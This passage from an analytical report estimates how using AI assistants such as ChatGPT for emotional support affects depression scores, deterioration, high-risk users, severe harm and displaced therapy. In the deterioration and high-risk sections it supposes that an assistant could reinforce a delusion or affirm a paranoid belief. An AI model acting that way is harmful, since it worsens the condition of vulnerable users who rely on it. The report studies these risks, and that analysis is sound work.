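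The average gain of 0.8 points is small. Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as the smallest clinically important change on the PHQ-9, and even their own result fell short of that. Comparing an average with that threshold is a little unfair, since an average of 0.8 could come from a few people gaining a lot and many gaining nothing. Still, an average this small means that most users wouldn't notice a difference.

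The low and high values are both unlikely, and a gain between 0.3 and 1.5 points seems much more likely. The high value, 2.5 points, assumes that everyone would be as badly off without the assistant as people on a waiting list, and that they lose no benefit by using it less than trial participants use a program.

These figures cover only depression. For anxiety, the effects of ChatGPT in the two trials were 0.27 and about 0.09, and neither was clearly different from zero. The benefit for anxiety is therefore probably no larger than for depression, and it is less certain.

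### How many people get worse

We assume that 7% of the 1,000 people, or 70, would deteriorate within the month without an assistant. Karyotaki and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate, 9.1%, in the control groups of unguided trials, which measured outcomes after 6 to 16 weeks. The rate was 6% to 8% in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, though they used much shorter scales.

For mental health apps, Linardon and colleagues found an odds ratio for deterioration of 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01). If it applied to assistants too, the calculation would be:

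Odds without the assistant: 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075

Odds with the assistant: 0.075 × 0.79 = 0.059

Share who deteriorate: 0.059 / 1.059 = 5.6%

About 56 people would deteriorate instead of 70, with a range from 45 to 71. With the odds ratio for unguided programs, 0.62, the estimate would be 45.

The average gain already includes the benefit to the 14 people who avoid deterioration. If everyone's score improves by 0.8 points, fewer people cross any given threshold for deterioration. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would cut a rate of 7% to about 5.1%, close to the 5.6% in the app trials. If an assistant doesn't relieve symptoms on average, there is no reason to expect fewer than 70 people to deteriorate.

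The protection against deterioration may also be brief. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App* reports that 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the controls had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 after eight weeks. By the later follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared, though many participants were missing by then. Applied to the 1,000 people, the eight-week result would mean 41 cases of deterioration, and the later result would mean 62.

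An assistant may also cause harms not counted in the odds ratio of 0.79, such as reinforcing a delusion. Fourteen such cases per 1,000 users would be enough to cancel the whole reduction. None of the trials of general assistants was large enough to rule out harm at that rate.

### Adding people whom trials exclude

People at high risk can use ChatGPT as easily as anyone else. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 users have suicidal thoughts, bipolar disorder or another condition that would have kept them out of most trials, and that 20% of them would deteriorate in a month without an assistant. The assumed 20% is slightly above the highest control-group rate in the pooled program trials, 17.4%.

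Without an assistant, 83 users would deteriorate: 63 of the 900 lower-risk users and 20 of the 100 high-risk users. With an assistant, about 51 of the lower-risk users would deteriorate, and the total would depend on how the assistant affects the high-risk users.

| Effect on the 100 high-risk users | High-risk users who deteriorate | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same protection as for everyone else | 16 | 67 |
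| No effect | 20 | 71 |
| Odds of deterioration double | 33 | 84 |
| Odds of deterioration triple | 43 | 93 |

If the assistant doubled the odds of deterioration in this one-tenth of users, the added harm would cancel the benefit to everyone else. A trial that excluded these users would find 56 cases of deterioration per 1,000 people with the assistant and 70 without it, and the researchers would conclude that the assistant was safe.

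We don't know which row is closest to the truth. An assistant could do the most good here by recognising a crisis and persuading someone to call a friend, or the most damage by affirming a paranoid belief. The reduction from 70 to 56 is therefore an estimate for the kind of people who get into trials, not for all users.

### Rare and severe harm

For events more serious than deterioration on a questionnaire, such as a suicide attempt or a first episode of psychosis, the trials of general assistants give only an upper limit on the rate. Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events among the 60 people they assigned to ChatGPT. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or 50 people per 1,000.

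Even that limit is too low, because not all 60 people answered the final survey. Counting 36 respondents raises the limit to 8%. A table in the same article implies that only 32 responded, which would raise it to 9%.

A report of no adverse events can also be wrong. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that all seven studies reporting none had described events that should have counted. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were also unlikely to have a severe event in three weeks, because the researchers had excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

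The 5% figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. People who use it for emotional support may well show such signs more often than other users, but even a rate ten times as high would be 0.7%, counting cases from any cause.

The larger trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives a much tighter limit, but only for a filtered assistant that people use once, for 20 minutes. None of its 2,302 participants reported seeing harmful or distressing content, so by the rule of three the true rate of such reports could be at most about 0.13%.

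A central estimate for severe harm would be a guess. A rate of one event per 10,000 users would matter a great deal across millions of people, but it would most likely produce no events among these 1,000.

### What the assistant replaces

So far, we have assumed that the assistant doesn't replace other help. That is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have lain awake worrying, or who is waiting for therapy. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months, and using ChatGPT for a month of that wait displaces little other help unless it leads the user to give up their place in the queue.

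If the assistant replaces a guided program, the user loses the benefit of that program. The table uses the invented patients from the 2021 analysis whose scores were in or near the range of the 1,000 users' scores. The benefit of an assistant in everyday use is estimated as the benefit of the unguided program multiplied by 0.6 (0.75 × 0.8).

| Starting PHQ-9 score | Guided program v usual care | Assistant v usual care | Points lost by switching to the assistant | Fewer people improved per 1,000 |
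|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 90 |

People with more severe symptoms gain about as much from an assistant as people with milder ones, but they lose much more by choosing it over a guided program. That loss is very small for someone with a score of 8, but at a score of 14 it is larger than the benefit expected from the assistant.

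The losses could be larger than in the table. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* reports an odds ratio of 2.49 for responding to treatment in a guided program compared with a control group. If 20% respond without treatment, 38% would respond with a guided program, compared with 25% in the central estimate for an assistant. About 140 fewer people per 1,000 would then respond with an assistant. But the calculation assumes that guided programs work as well in ordinary clinics as in trials, and people probably use them less in clinics too.

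People who replace a therapist with an assistant would lose more. *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People* cites a review that found internet CBT and face-to-face CBT had comparable effects, so the loss should be at least similar to that from giving up a guided program. The estimated effect of face-to-face therapy ranges from 0.31 with corrections for bias to 0.63 without them, or about 1.6 to 3.2 PHQ-9 points. Someone who gave up that therapy for an assistant that improved their score by 0.7 or 0.8 points would end up 0.9 to 2.4 points worse off. About 60 to 170 fewer people per 1,000 would improve.

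Therapy takes longer than a month to have its full effect, so this loss would be smaller in the first month and grow later. Deterioration rates might not show the difference, because the 5.6% estimated for an assistant is within the range of roughly 3% to 10% that *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* gives for psychotherapy patients. But a therapist can notice that a patient is getting worse and change the treatment.

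An assistant can also replace friends. When participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI for two weeks, 41.5% of their comments described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% of comments mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, although 18.8% described seeking more contact in general. An exploratory analysis suggested that spending more time with others, and finding that time more satisfying, explained part of the fall in loneliness.

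None of this would change the estimate in PHQ-9 points, because giving up AI had no detectable effect on mood or general well-being. But a user could become slightly less depressed and slightly lonelier in the same month. The evidence on loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than a task-based assistant. It also notes that the pairs in the trial where students texted each other had briefly met in person first, which may have given the human partners an advantage over the chatbot.

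### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Values tried | Effect of the assistant in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant replaces | Nothing, a guided program or a therapist | From 0.8 better to 2.4 worse |
| What non-users are like | Usual care or a waiting list | 0.5 to 1.5 better |
| Assistant relative to a program | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.0 better |
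| Share of benefit that survives everyday use | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.0 better |

The assumption about what the assistant replaces matters most, and it is the only one of the four that can turn the average benefit into a loss. The assumed rate of natural improvement doesn't affect the estimated benefit in points, but it has a modest effect on the number of people who improve. If 10% would improve without help, about 30 more people per 1,000 improve with the assistant, and if 40% would, about 60 more do.

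Even so, the average user would be worse off only if many people gave up treatment. If each user who replaced a therapist lost between 0.9 and 2.4 points, and every other user gained 0.8, the gains and losses would cancel out when between a quarter and a half of users had replaced one. In the King's College London survey, one in ten people said they had used AI instead of seeing a trained mental health professional. At that share, the average user would still gain about 0.5 to 0.6 points.

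The share who replace treatment may be higher among the people who use assistants most for support, and some of those who replace it would have more severe symptoms than these 1,000 people. For someone like the invented patient with a score of 25, a guided program lowers the final score by 3.3 points compared with usual care, and an assistant might lower it by 0.7. Her final score would then be 2.6 points higher, and therefore worse, if she chose the assistant over the program. More than three typical users, each improving by 0.8 points, would be needed to offset that difference in the average.
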